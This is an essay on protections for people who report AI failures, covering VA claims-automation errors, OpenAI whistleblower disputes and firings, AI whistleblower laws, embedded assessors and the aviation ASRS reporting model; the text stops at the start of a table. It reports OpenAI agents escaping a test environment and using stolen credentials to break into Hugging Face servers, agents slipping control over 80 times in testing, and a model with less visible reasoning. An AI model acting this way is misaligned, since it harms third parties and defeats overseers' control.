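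Federal employees can have legal protection when they talk to the press. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to remove marshals from some flights. MacLean had broken an agency regulation, but the court held that only a statute or certain presidential orders could take away his protection. VA staff could still lose protection by releasing veterans' private information, which several federal statutes restrict. A claims processor therefore takes much less legal risk by describing a tool's errors to a reporter than by handing over a veteran's file.

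VA employees have told reporters that automated claims tools make mistakes and that working slowly enough to catch them is risky. In *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*, Hogan (2026) reported employees' complaints that an automated tool's mistakes can delay benefits or cause VA to deny them. Jason Anderson, a former claims rater, told The War Horse, a news site about military life, that Automated Decision Support was "really hit or miss". He said it helped him work faster, but he often had to find what it had missed.

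Anderson left VA in May 2025, and VA estimates that it updates the system every six to eight weeks, so some of the faults he saw may be gone. Leaving also made it easier for him to use his name. Many of the current employees who spoke to NOTUS did so anonymously. One said that "everyone is afraid", that hitting the targets and "making the secretary look good" mattered most, and that failing to do so would bring trouble.

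That comes closer to political pressure than anything in the fellow's case, but it is an anonymous account from one employee, and it concerns production targets rather than an order to hide AI errors. Production targets can still discourage reports without such an order. VA staff must spend 80% of their working hours on cases, and employees said they no longer get an allowance for computer problems or meetings with a supervisor. Clicking "approve" is quicker than documenting a tool's mistake, so an examiner who stops to document one may fall behind, and she can eventually lose her job for missing the target.

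VA's spokesman, Quinn Slaven, told NOTUS that the department's accuracy had risen while its backlog fell. He also told The War Horse that VA had improved Automated Decision Support after the 2023 inspection. VA had been planning another tool, Smart Ratings Recommendation, which would go further and propose the disability rating for a person to approve, but Slaven said VA had paused it indefinitely.

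## Raising a failure inside an AI company

An engineer at an AI company who finds a dangerous fault in a model has no inspector general to report it to. The Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers the VA's claims processors, does not cover her, and no single federal law protects whistleblowers in private companies. Her contract makes much of what she knows confidential, and she may own shares that would lose value if the fault became public.

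The best-known disputes of this kind have been at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Several involve models that the company was still testing rather than deployed tools. But staff face much the same obstacles in reporting faults in either, and a fault that a company ignores in testing can reach all its customers at release.

### What keeps company staff quiet

In an AI company, the evidence of a failure is often itself a trade secret. An engineer who tells an outsider "our monitor loses track when two agents share a task" has reported a fault, but has also explained how to get past the monitor. A caseworker in an agency, by contrast, can usually describe a tool's errors without revealing anything confidential except personal data.

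Under federal rule 21F-17, companies can't use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. The SEC has made enforcing the rule less of a priority under the current administration, according to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm Debevoise. The rule also covers only reports about securities violations. The engineer may have something to report to the SEC if the company falsely told investors that it monitored all its models, but probably not if it told them nothing about monitoring.

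The prospect of losing shares can keep staff quiet even if no one threatens them. AI companies pay staff partly in equity, which typically vests (becomes the employee's own) over several years. If an engineer has a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years and the company fires her after one, she loses $3 million. An SEC award could offset that loss, since a whistleblower whose information leads to a successful case can receive 10–30% of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million. But the SEC would have to collect between $10 million and $30 million for her award to replace what she lost, and it awarded only $60 million to all whistleblowers in fiscal 2025.

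Few outsiders can tell whether an employee who reports an AI failure is right. To check whether a model hides what it is doing, an outsider needs the model, the company's internal records and the skill to interpret them, and the company controls access to the model and the records. A benefit payment is easier to check, because a claimant's lawyer can compare it with the rules using a calculator.

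She may also have no law to cite, whereas the Australian lawyers who objected to Robodebt could name the legislation it conflicted with. Most state laws protect private employees only when they report a breach of the law, and many of the dangers that worry AI researchers aren't illegal yet, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), a call for stronger protection.

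### The 2024 dispute over leaving OpenAI

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The threat of losing equity could still silence people who thought OpenAI might act on it.

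In June of that year, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns outside their companies, as South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted the letter, which asked AI companies to do four things:

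- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop punishing critics through their vested pay
- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise
- support "a culture of open criticism", as long as staff protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

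The last request is the boldest, because it would let an employee decide that the other processes had failed. The signatories said they were asking because "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024).

OpenAI has since given up the non-disparagement clause, and a California law now requires the largest developers to give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. But companies and staff still disagree about when an employee may talk to an independent organization with relevant expertise. In April 2024, OpenAI fired a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

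### A warning before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and get information they needed for a task. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later sued OpenAI over this and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

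Two OpenAI employees had apparently seen the weakness months earlier. They warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, takes this account from a letter by 20 Democratic members of Congress, who cite The New York Times. The lawmakers added that OpenAI didn't mention the warnings in its reply to an earlier letter about its security.

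If the account is right, the two employees did what a reporting policy would normally require. Before the harm occurred, they took a specific problem to people with the power to fix it. The executives reportedly gave a commercial reason for their response. An employee who gets an answer like that may decide there is no point in reporting the next problem, which is how acquiescent silence starts.

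### Three dismissals in October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. OpenAI had let researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine its records of the attack.

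The firings followed a leak investigation. On September 1, The Information, a technology news site, published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improves performance but makes its reasoning steps less visible to people. OpenAI tried to find the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. It reportedly found that they had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear.

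OpenAI said publicly that the three employees it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told NPR that each had broken policy more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

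The three deny leaking to The Information and say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside. Each reports hearing a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak says OpenAI's stated reason was "the way I communicated with METR", with no details and nothing in writing.
- Balesni says it was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".
- Wang says it was opening an executive's email. She says she had access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it hadn't done so.

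The public record shows the dismissals, the three people's jobs and what each side has said since. Nobody outside has seen the policies OpenAI says the three broke, or a list of what it says they shared. The messages that could settle the dispute may no longer exist. The researchers may have used disappearing messages to hide a leak, or because doing so is common among people who work on security.

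Both accounts could also be partly true. Wang might have broken a rule by opening the inbox, and OpenAI might have enforced that rule because it disliked her views. She had championed "pacing", which means slowing development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. More than a thousand staff of leading AI companies endorsed the idea in July. The researchers' claim of a pretext would look stronger if other OpenAI staff had kept access they didn't need or used disappearing messages without losing their jobs.

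Three fired members of OpenAI's safety team wrote to its safety leadership that abrupt firings like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Firings could have this effect even if every one was justified. OpenAI may have good legal or privacy reasons for saying little about them, but colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, and the most cautious may stop talking to outsiders altogether.

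### Why talking to an evaluator became the disputed act

OpenAI had invited METR to investigate, and Korbak has said that "talking to METR was my job". Someone in that position has to answer detailed questions about the company's systems, and a helpful answer may reveal something the company wants kept secret. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". So Balesni did share some materials, and the disagreement may be about whether they were still sensitive.

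The reason for secrecy depends on what the information was. Bloomberg reported that at least some of it related to the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A leak could help an attacker if the information described how OpenAI protects its systems. If it described a model whose reasoning is hard to see, a competitor might want it, but so would a safety evaluator, because hidden reasoning makes a model harder to monitor.

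California law probably doesn't protect this kind of sharing. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that the state protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying the law "probably shouldn't" protect it, though Bullock withheld judgment on whether the firings were right.

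Bullock has a point. If the law protected sharing with any group that called itself a safety organization, a company could hardly keep a secret, and a rival could set up such a group. But an official who receives a technical warning may not be able to judge it, and the engineer may not be sure of it herself until she has talked to someone at a place like METR. Legislators could protect disclosures to a short list of approved evaluators who are bound to secrecy. Without such a rule, the company decides which conversations with an evaluator are part of the job and which are leaks, and an employee may learn only afterwards that hers was a leak.

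### An executive's dismissal and two resignations

An earlier dismissal at OpenAI is just as hard to judge from outside. In January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to the risky launch of an "adult mode" and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies, and that her departure had nothing to do with what she had raised. Sayidali and colleagues treat the case as part of a pattern of silencing insiders, but they also write that almost no one can prove the firing was retaliation. The timing fits their suspicion, though it would look the same if someone had made a genuine complaint against her that month.

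Others have left by choice. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. NPR reported that the Hugging Face attack had contributed to the decision. By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

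The economist Albert Hirschman called these two responses to a failing organization "exit" and "voice". Someone who has resigned can't be fired, and Coxon's warning got far more attention than an internal memo would have. But a person who has left won't see the next failure. Confidentiality agreements also usually still apply, so a former employee can more easily warn about where AI is heading than describe a specific fault in a particular model.

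On October 8 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged staff who prioritize safety to leave the leading AI companies. If many did, the companies might change course to keep the rest, but they might also lose the people most likely to object. Schuster and colleagues suggest that this happens in public agencies.

### Whether the pressure is political

The reasons on record in these disputes are leaks of company information, shipping dates and alleged misconduct. No public evidence shows that any of the dismissals or resignations had a political cause. Showing one would require something like a message from an official before a firing, or a manager's note that a report might upset the government.

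Governments can make AI companies afraid to admit failures. The Pentagon has cut Anthropic off as a supplier in their dispute over permitted uses. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company couldn't restore them until July 1, as Conner recounts in *The Many Open Questions*. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Whatever the reasons for each action, managers at any AI company now know that the government can take their best products off the market for nearly three weeks.

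Political pressure could reach an engineer through her manager. A manager who expects officials to react badly to a fault might ask her to keep rechecking it until after a release, or to take the word "deceptive" out of a test report. The engineer might never hear the government mentioned. This is an inference from the government's power and the companies' incentives, and only the government's power is documented. A manager worried about customers or investors might ask for the same things.

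Congress may soon tie AI companies' contracts more closely to the failures they admit. A bipartisan Senate bill would direct the defense secretary to create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon has good reason to want such reports, since its staff rely on the models, but a supplier would be reporting its failures to a customer that can end its contract. The requirement would probably work better if the Pentagon punished a late report more heavily than a prompt one.

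Politicians also press AI companies to admit more. The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until independent oversight is in place. They also asked 11 sets of questions, with answers due by November 13, but as members of the minority party they couldn't force the company to respond. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that OpenAI's management had to take responsibility for its agents' attacks. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic.

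Pressure to disclose failures can itself make a company more careful about what it admits. OpenAI told the California attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the attorney general cited that number against it in his lawsuit. He also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling his subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. These are allegations, and suing a company over a public danger is ordinary law enforcement. A company lawyer could read the complaint as a reason to write down less, or as a warning that withholding information makes things worse.

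### Laws that protect AI company staff

Rules in force in California and the European Union protect some of the people who report dangers from AI. Proposed US federal rules would do the same.

| Law | Who it covers | Which disclosures | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of developers of the most advanced models whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, if they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside with power to act | Contractors and most other staff; smaller harms; disclosures to evaluators or the press |
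| EU Whistleblower Directive, which has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act, if they tell the employer or an authority; going public in limited cases | Dangers that break no rule; probably of little use to someone whose job is outside the EU |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US Senate bill from May 2025 | Employees working on AI; a version attached to a defense bill adds contractors | A breach of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, if they tell someone inside or the government | It was still a proposal in August 2026; disclosures to evaluators or the press |

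SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Someone who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack might have struggled to argue that it would meet this threshold, though they could have said that agents able to escape a test might cause much more harm elsewhere.

She might have done better to allege a breach of SB 53, because that allegation doesn't depend on a minimum level of harm. The act requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state. If a company's framework promises monitoring that isn't happening, a safety employee who reports this has a good claim to protection. Staff can therefore safely report more when their company promises more, which unfortunately gives the company a reason to promise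 less.

The EU's rules cover more people, and they sometimes protect those who go public, such as when someone has reported a breach and no authority has acted in time, or when the danger is imminent. In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel where people can report breaches of the AI Act anonymously. But a report must still concern a breach, so the directive doesn't clearly protect a researcher who thinks a lawful model is dangerous.

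The US bill would close that gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it, and in June 2026 he and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Grassley's bill uses a phrase from the law that protects federal employees, "substantial and specific" danger, which courts have applied for decades without requiring a catastrophe. The employee would need only a reasonable belief, and her employer couldn't force the dispute into private arbitration. Sayidali and colleagues call the bill the strongest of the current proposals but argue that it still leaves out some of the pressures that keep AI staff quiet.

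Ordinary state law still applies. California's labor code protects employees at any company who report a suspected breach of the law, whether internally or to the government. New York also protects employees who report some dangers even when no law has been broken. Debevoise warns employers that an employee dismissed after raising concerns about weak AI safeguards could sue under either state's law.

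All three sets of rules are poorly suited to everyday failures. Suppose an engineer at a small contractor knows that the benefits tool misreads back pay. Her employer doesn't build the most advanced models, and cutting people's rent support is unlikely to count as a catastrophe or a threat to national security. If the customer is a federal agency, the separate rules for contractors' employees may protect her better than a law written for AI.

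### Outside assessors inside the company

Some AI companies now let outside assessors work inside them, which gives staff someone independent to talk to who is already allowed to see confidential information. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood six days to investigate. Their report revealed the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved, but they called the investigation brief. Longer access would let assessors look for faults before an attack and ask staff what worries them.

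In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The three fired researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or narrow its work with METR. OpenAI didn't end that work, but may have narrowed it, depending on what the agreed scope leaves out.

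Under these arrangements, assessors are somewhat less independent of the AI company than bank examiners are of a bank. Bank examiners work for the government and the law requires banks to admit them, whereas an AI company chose its assessors and could presumably decline to renew their agreements. But assessors who don't work for the government may be less exposed to political pressure than an official whose superiors have promised that AI will succeed.

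Redactions and delays matter most when the finding is bad. A company has good reason to black out a detail that would help an attacker, but readers may need that detail to understand the failure. Even a short delay can make a report much less useful, since by then the model may have reached millions of people or been replaced by a newer one.

The public descriptions of these agreements cover what assessors may see and publish. It matters more to an engineer whether she can bring the assessors a problem without asking her manager first, and whether they must keep her name from the company. She should get written confirmation of both, and of what she may show them, before she says anything sensitive. By Korbak's account, having METR as part of the job was not enough protection.

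## Building a reporting channel that leaders cannot silence

Staff at agencies and AI companies can usually report a failure to someone, but that person often answers to people the report would embarrass. A better channel would stop those people from reading a report first, tracing its author or suppressing it. Aviation already has such channels, and the main US one, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), turned 50 in April 2026. Anyone planning a channel for AI failures faces the same choices as the designers of ASRS, who had to decide who would run it, who could use it, how to handle names, what protection reporters would get, who had to respond and who would pay.

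### Who runs the channel

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountaintop, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline, United, warned its own pilots, but there was no way to warn pilots at every other airline. United also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, but the FAA "said it didn't know what to do with the information", Linda Connell, a former director of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), recalled in *Secret is safe*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA.

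In 1975 the FAA announced a reporting program that NASA described two decades later as confidential and non-punitive. Pilots avoided it. The FAA could fine them or suspend their licenses, and they remembered an earlier FAA study of near collisions. Eisenbraun (1980) writes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that people who had supplied information for that study believed the FAA had manipulated or omitted what they supplied. According to AOPA, the new program had received no reports after six months, but Eisenbraun says reports rose about tenfold once NASA took over, which implies there had been some, though evidently very few.

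The pilots' union told the FAA that the agency should not and could not receive the reports itself. The FAA eventually agreed that its enforcement role would discourage people from reporting, and it asked NASA, which does aviation research and can't punish pilots, to run the system. NASA began running it in April 1976. The designers had expected about 2,000 reports a year and soon got more than 5,000. NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total.

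An agency could run the reporting channel itself, which is cheap and sends reports to people who know the work. But the caseworker's complaint about back pay would then go to colleagues of whoever chose the AI tool. A regulator would be more independent and could order a repair, though staff who had made mistakes with the tool would fear the regulator, as the pilots feared the FAA.

A third party avoids both problems but usually can't make anyone act. NASA has sent more than 8,150 alerts to organizations that can fix a hazard, and it leaves the decision to them. Alerts can still work when the regulator is part of the problem. Pilots reported that mirrors at a solar power plant the FAA had approved in the California desert were sending blinding light into their cockpits. After NASA's ASRS issued an alert, the complaints also reached the state's energy commission, and the mirrors eventually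 stopped pointing that way.

A national audit office or a university might run the channel for AI tools, as NASA does for aviation, if it hadn't bought or built the tools and had no power over the people using them. It would need some readers who understand benefits law and others who understand software. NASA's analysts cover every branch of aviation, and many have worked in it. If the host hires a contractor to read the reports, as NASA does, it should check that the contractor doesn't sell AI to the agencies concerned.

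### Who may report

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes reports from anyone. Of the 8,846 it received in February 2026, pilots sent 6,113, flight attendants 1,302, controllers 266 and mechanics 260. Several of these groups have their own forms, since a mechanic and a flight attendant notice different things.

If only agency staff could report AI failures, the channel would miss reports from the contractor's engineer, who knows what the last update changed, and from the claimant, who may be the first to see the wrong letter. Opening the channel to everyone would mean that somebody has to sort the reports, because many claimants will report decisions that are correct but unwelcome. A separate form asking claimants what the letter got wrong would help.

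Denmark went further and made reporting compulsory for pilots, controllers, aircraft mechanics and airports. A duty to report could make it easier for staff to speak up under political pressure, because a caseworker can tell her boss that she had no choice. But the duty is hard to enforce when people may not have noticed the failure. An office that disciplined clerks for not reporting an AI error would probably teach them to say they hadn't seen it. A duty makes more sense for a team leader or supplier who has already received a complaint.

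### Confidential first, anonymous later

ASRS keeps a reporter's identity only for a short time, then deliberately removes it. Each report arrives with an identification strip listing the reporter's name and contact details. Staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, they send it with the name attached to the Justice Department or to accident investigators, and notify the FAA. They also check for urgent hazards.

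An analyst who needs more detail phones the reporter. In 1979, about 16% of reports needed a call, and analysts reached roughly 70% of those people. NASA then sends the strip back as a receipt, keeps no copy, and deletes anything else that could identify the people involved. It may even replace the airport's name with "ZZZ". In 1980, NASA aimed to finish this within 72 hours. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), nobody has ever breached the system's confidentiality under NASA.

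A fully anonymous channel would rule out those phone calls, and a permanently confidential one would keep a list of names that somebody could later demand. The ASRS method also has a drawback, because once the strip with the reporter's name is gone, nobody can ask her new questions or easily verify what she wrote.

A promise of confidentiality needs a law behind it. In 1997, freedom of information rules forced Denmark's aviation regulator to reveal what was in its reports. Airlines complained, and accident investigators stopped giving the regulator supplementary information. The next year it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of the regulator's directors (Christensen, 2007). Dekker and Laursen describe a wider pattern in which reports increased hugely when systems became confidential, and fell sharply or stopped where legal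 proceedings threatened to expose the people who had sent them.

Reports about AI tools are harder to anonymize. The time of an error helps a technician identify the tool's version, but it may also let the agency find the user in the tool's logs. The channel's operators could withhold the exact time and ask the supplier which versions ran that month. Reports can also contain claimants' data. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, warn that reporting systems can leak data and that attackers may target them.

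### What immunity the reporter gets

Pilots who report to ASRS get two kinds of protection. The FAA can't use the report against them in an enforcement action, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. And if the FAA learns of the same mistake some other way, such as from a controller, it will still not fine the pilot or suspend her license, as long as she meets four conditions:

- she broke the rule by accident
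- the case involved no crime, no accident and no sign that she is unfit to fly
- the FAA hasn't found her in violation in the previous five years
- she can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it

The FAA may still record that she broke the rule. The returned identification strip is her proof that she reported, which gives her a reason to write promptly.

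An earlier FAA scheme for reporting near collisions, which ran from 1968 to 1971, provides some evidence that immunity matters. The FAA withdrew immunity after about a year, reports fell sharply, and the scheme ended because too few came in to be useful.

Denmark offers a clearer comparison. In 2000, the head of the air traffic controllers' association explained on national television why his members didn't report, and the next year parliament unanimously changed the law. Since August 2001, reporting has been mandatory and confidential, and someone who reports within 72 hours can't be prosecuted or disciplined unless the case involves an accident, sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse. Revealing a reporter's identity is an offense.

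Denmark's air traffic controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the law and 980 in the first year after it, according to GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation safety specialists. Reports of aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow, probably the most comparable figure, only about tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Most of the other reports concerned lesser events that controllers had apparently not reported at all before. Pilots' reports, which had existed in an older form, rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

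The law introduced a duty to report, secrecy and immunity at once, so these figures can't show which mattered most. The air traffic service also briefed its controllers extensively and let them report electronically. But the change lasted, with the regulator receiving 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and still averaging about 3,700 a year in 2007.

The European Union adopted the same three principles in a 2003 directive, which each country had to write into its own law. It later passed Regulation 376/2014, which applies directly in every member state. The European Commission (2021) says the regulation is meant to ensure that safety information is "reported, collected, stored, protected, exchanged, disseminated and analysed". A national government embarrassed by aviation reports couldn't repeal the regulation by itself.

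Prosecutors can undo a regulator's promise if the law doesn't bind them. In 1998 a Delta jet had to abandon its takeoff in Amsterdam because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Three controllers later faced criminal charges, and the court found them partly to blame but didn't punish them. Moxon reported for FlightGlobal that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, said the case encourages a "don't get caught" culture.

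Aviation's immunity would suit some AI users, such as the VA clinicians who may face penalties for inappropriate use of a chatbot. VA's health system could promise not to penalize accidental unauthorized use that a clinician reports within 10 days. But the FAA's waiver covers only the FAA's own penalties. It doesn't stop an airline from dismissing a pilot, and a caseworker is more likely to fear dismissal than a regulator's penalty. An AI reporting channel therefore also needs a ban on retaliation by employers, like Denmark's protection against discipline.

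### Retaliation and rewards

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what encourages and deters whistleblowers. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from public lists of well-known whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries, and spent up to three hours researching each one. Between 57% and 67% of these people suffered retaliation, a range that reflects cases where the sources were inconclusive. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged about half of the careers and helped between 17% and 30%.

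At least 13 of the 30 feared retaliation and at least 12 doubted that anyone would act on their report, but all of them reported anyway. The sample excludes people who stayed silent out of fear or doubt, so it can't show how many more would speak if they had better protection. It also includes only people who eventually succeeded, most of them famous. Since a dismissal or a death threat helps make a case famous, an ordinary employee's risk of retaliation may well be lower than 57%.

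Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, and two of those were later exposed. Beri and Baker say the number is low partly because anonymous sources rarely become well known and partly because of stress. They still recommend that an AI whistleblower office accept anonymous tips.

They also recommend paying whistleblowers a share of any fine, at least as large as the 10–30% that the SEC pays. In their sample, at least 26 people had a moral motive and only eight had a financial one, but just four had used a legal process that could have paid them. They cite a review of experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. The evidence on whether money weakens moral motives is mixed.

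Rewarding staff with a share of the fine works only when there is a fine. It could suit an engineer whose company breaks an AI law, but a benefits office that misreads back pay will rarely pay a fine, and a near miss doesn't lead to one. A public channel could help most people more by limiting their losses. It might pay for a lawyer, or pay a dismissed employee's salary until a tribunal decides whether the dismissal was retaliation.

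### Who must answer, and by when

Staff will stop using even a perfectly safe channel if nothing seems to happen after they report. GAIN Working Group E warns that a reporting system "will die out" if people don't see the benefits. Denmark's air traffic service acknowledges each report when it arrives and tells the controller when the analysis is finished. It set a 10-week limit on investigations. Twice a year, it reviews reported events with all its controllers in groups, replaying the radar recordings where it can.

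Reports also have to lead to changes. After Danish reports showed aircraft straying onto runways, the regulator ran a campaign in autumn 2002 and traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout. According to Christensen, such events in private aviation fell from 52 in 2003 to nine in 2006. The total number of reports stayed about the same, which suggests that the drop was not due to people reporting less.

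An AI channel could set three deadlines. Within a day or two of a report, the agency would have to decide whether to keep the tool running while somebody checks it, and preserve the tool's logs. EU law requires certain AI systems' logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a slow attack on an AI agent may go undiscovered for longer than that. Within perhaps two weeks, the agency would have to tell the reporter whether anyone could reproduce the error. By the third deadline, a named official with the power to fix the tool, withdraw it or leave it alone would have to sign a written decision on which to do.

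Meeting deadlines takes money and attention. The Danish air traffic service set up a department with six investigators but still fully investigated only the more serious events. If every misspelled name started a 10-week inquiry, nobody would have time to investigate the back pay error.

### Who pays

The FAA pays for ASRS and grants the immunity, while NASA sets policy and runs the system. The FAA therefore pays for information it benefits from, but it can also weaken the system by withholding money. In 2025, when the government asked for comments on ASRS, some pilots worried that it was planning cuts. The pilots' association heard that the request was part of a routine review, according to Wiles in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

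ASRS is already thinly staffed for its workload. According to AOPA's article, it has 28 full- and part-time staff and received 94,302 reports in 2017. At least two analysts read each report, so if all 28 staff did nothing else, each would have to read about 27 reports every working day.

The SEC has a similar problem. It received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024, and Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 people sift its tips, or about 500 to 830 tips per person. A fraud tip may take far longer to check than a report about a confusing taxiway, so the number per person doesn't show which office is worse off.

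An agency could fund an AI reporting channel with a fee on each AI contract. A fee of, say, 1% would raise more money as the agency bought more AI, though it might tempt officials to write smaller contracts. Money that a legislature sets aside for several years is safer from the agency's leaders, but the legislature has to be willing to provide it.

### The FAA chief who tried to end immunity

In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would end immunity for people who reported to ASRS. At the time, a single report protected everyone involved in the event. Bond said this let violators escape and that his regional directors had learned nothing significant from the reports. Yet pilots had reported that controllers directed them too low over high ground near Las Vegas. Those reports had led NASA to alert the FAA, which had changed its procedures there.

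Critics suspected another motive. ASRS had contradicted the FAA's projections of near collisions, and a safety consultant for a consumer group said the FAA wanted to prevent further conflicts with its policies. These accusations come from Bond's opponents, but a leader who wanted to silence a reporting channel could have made the same arguments about enforcement.

Bond had asked ASRS's advisory committee, which included pilots and controllers, for its views, then ignored them. A House subcommittee questioned him in April, wasn't satisfied and called him back. Its chairman, John Burton, told Bond he had probably violated the law by not giving the public notice and a chance to comment. Before the second hearing, Bond agreed to wait and negotiate with the committee.

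The compromise limited immunity to the person who files the report, and only if she has no earlier violation. The FAA has since narrowed that condition to violations in the past five years. In return, the FAA wrote the ban on using reports for enforcement into its regulations. The ban is still there, and a new administrator can't remove it just by announcing a change.

Bond was a fairly mild opponent. He had not asked for names, he backed down when Congress objected, and he needed the cooperation of pilots, who could have stopped reporting. NASA runs ASRS, which makes it independent of the FAA, but the president is in charge of both agencies and would be harder to resist than an FAA administrator.

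### What hostile leaders can do

| Hostile move | Defense | Who has to uphold it |
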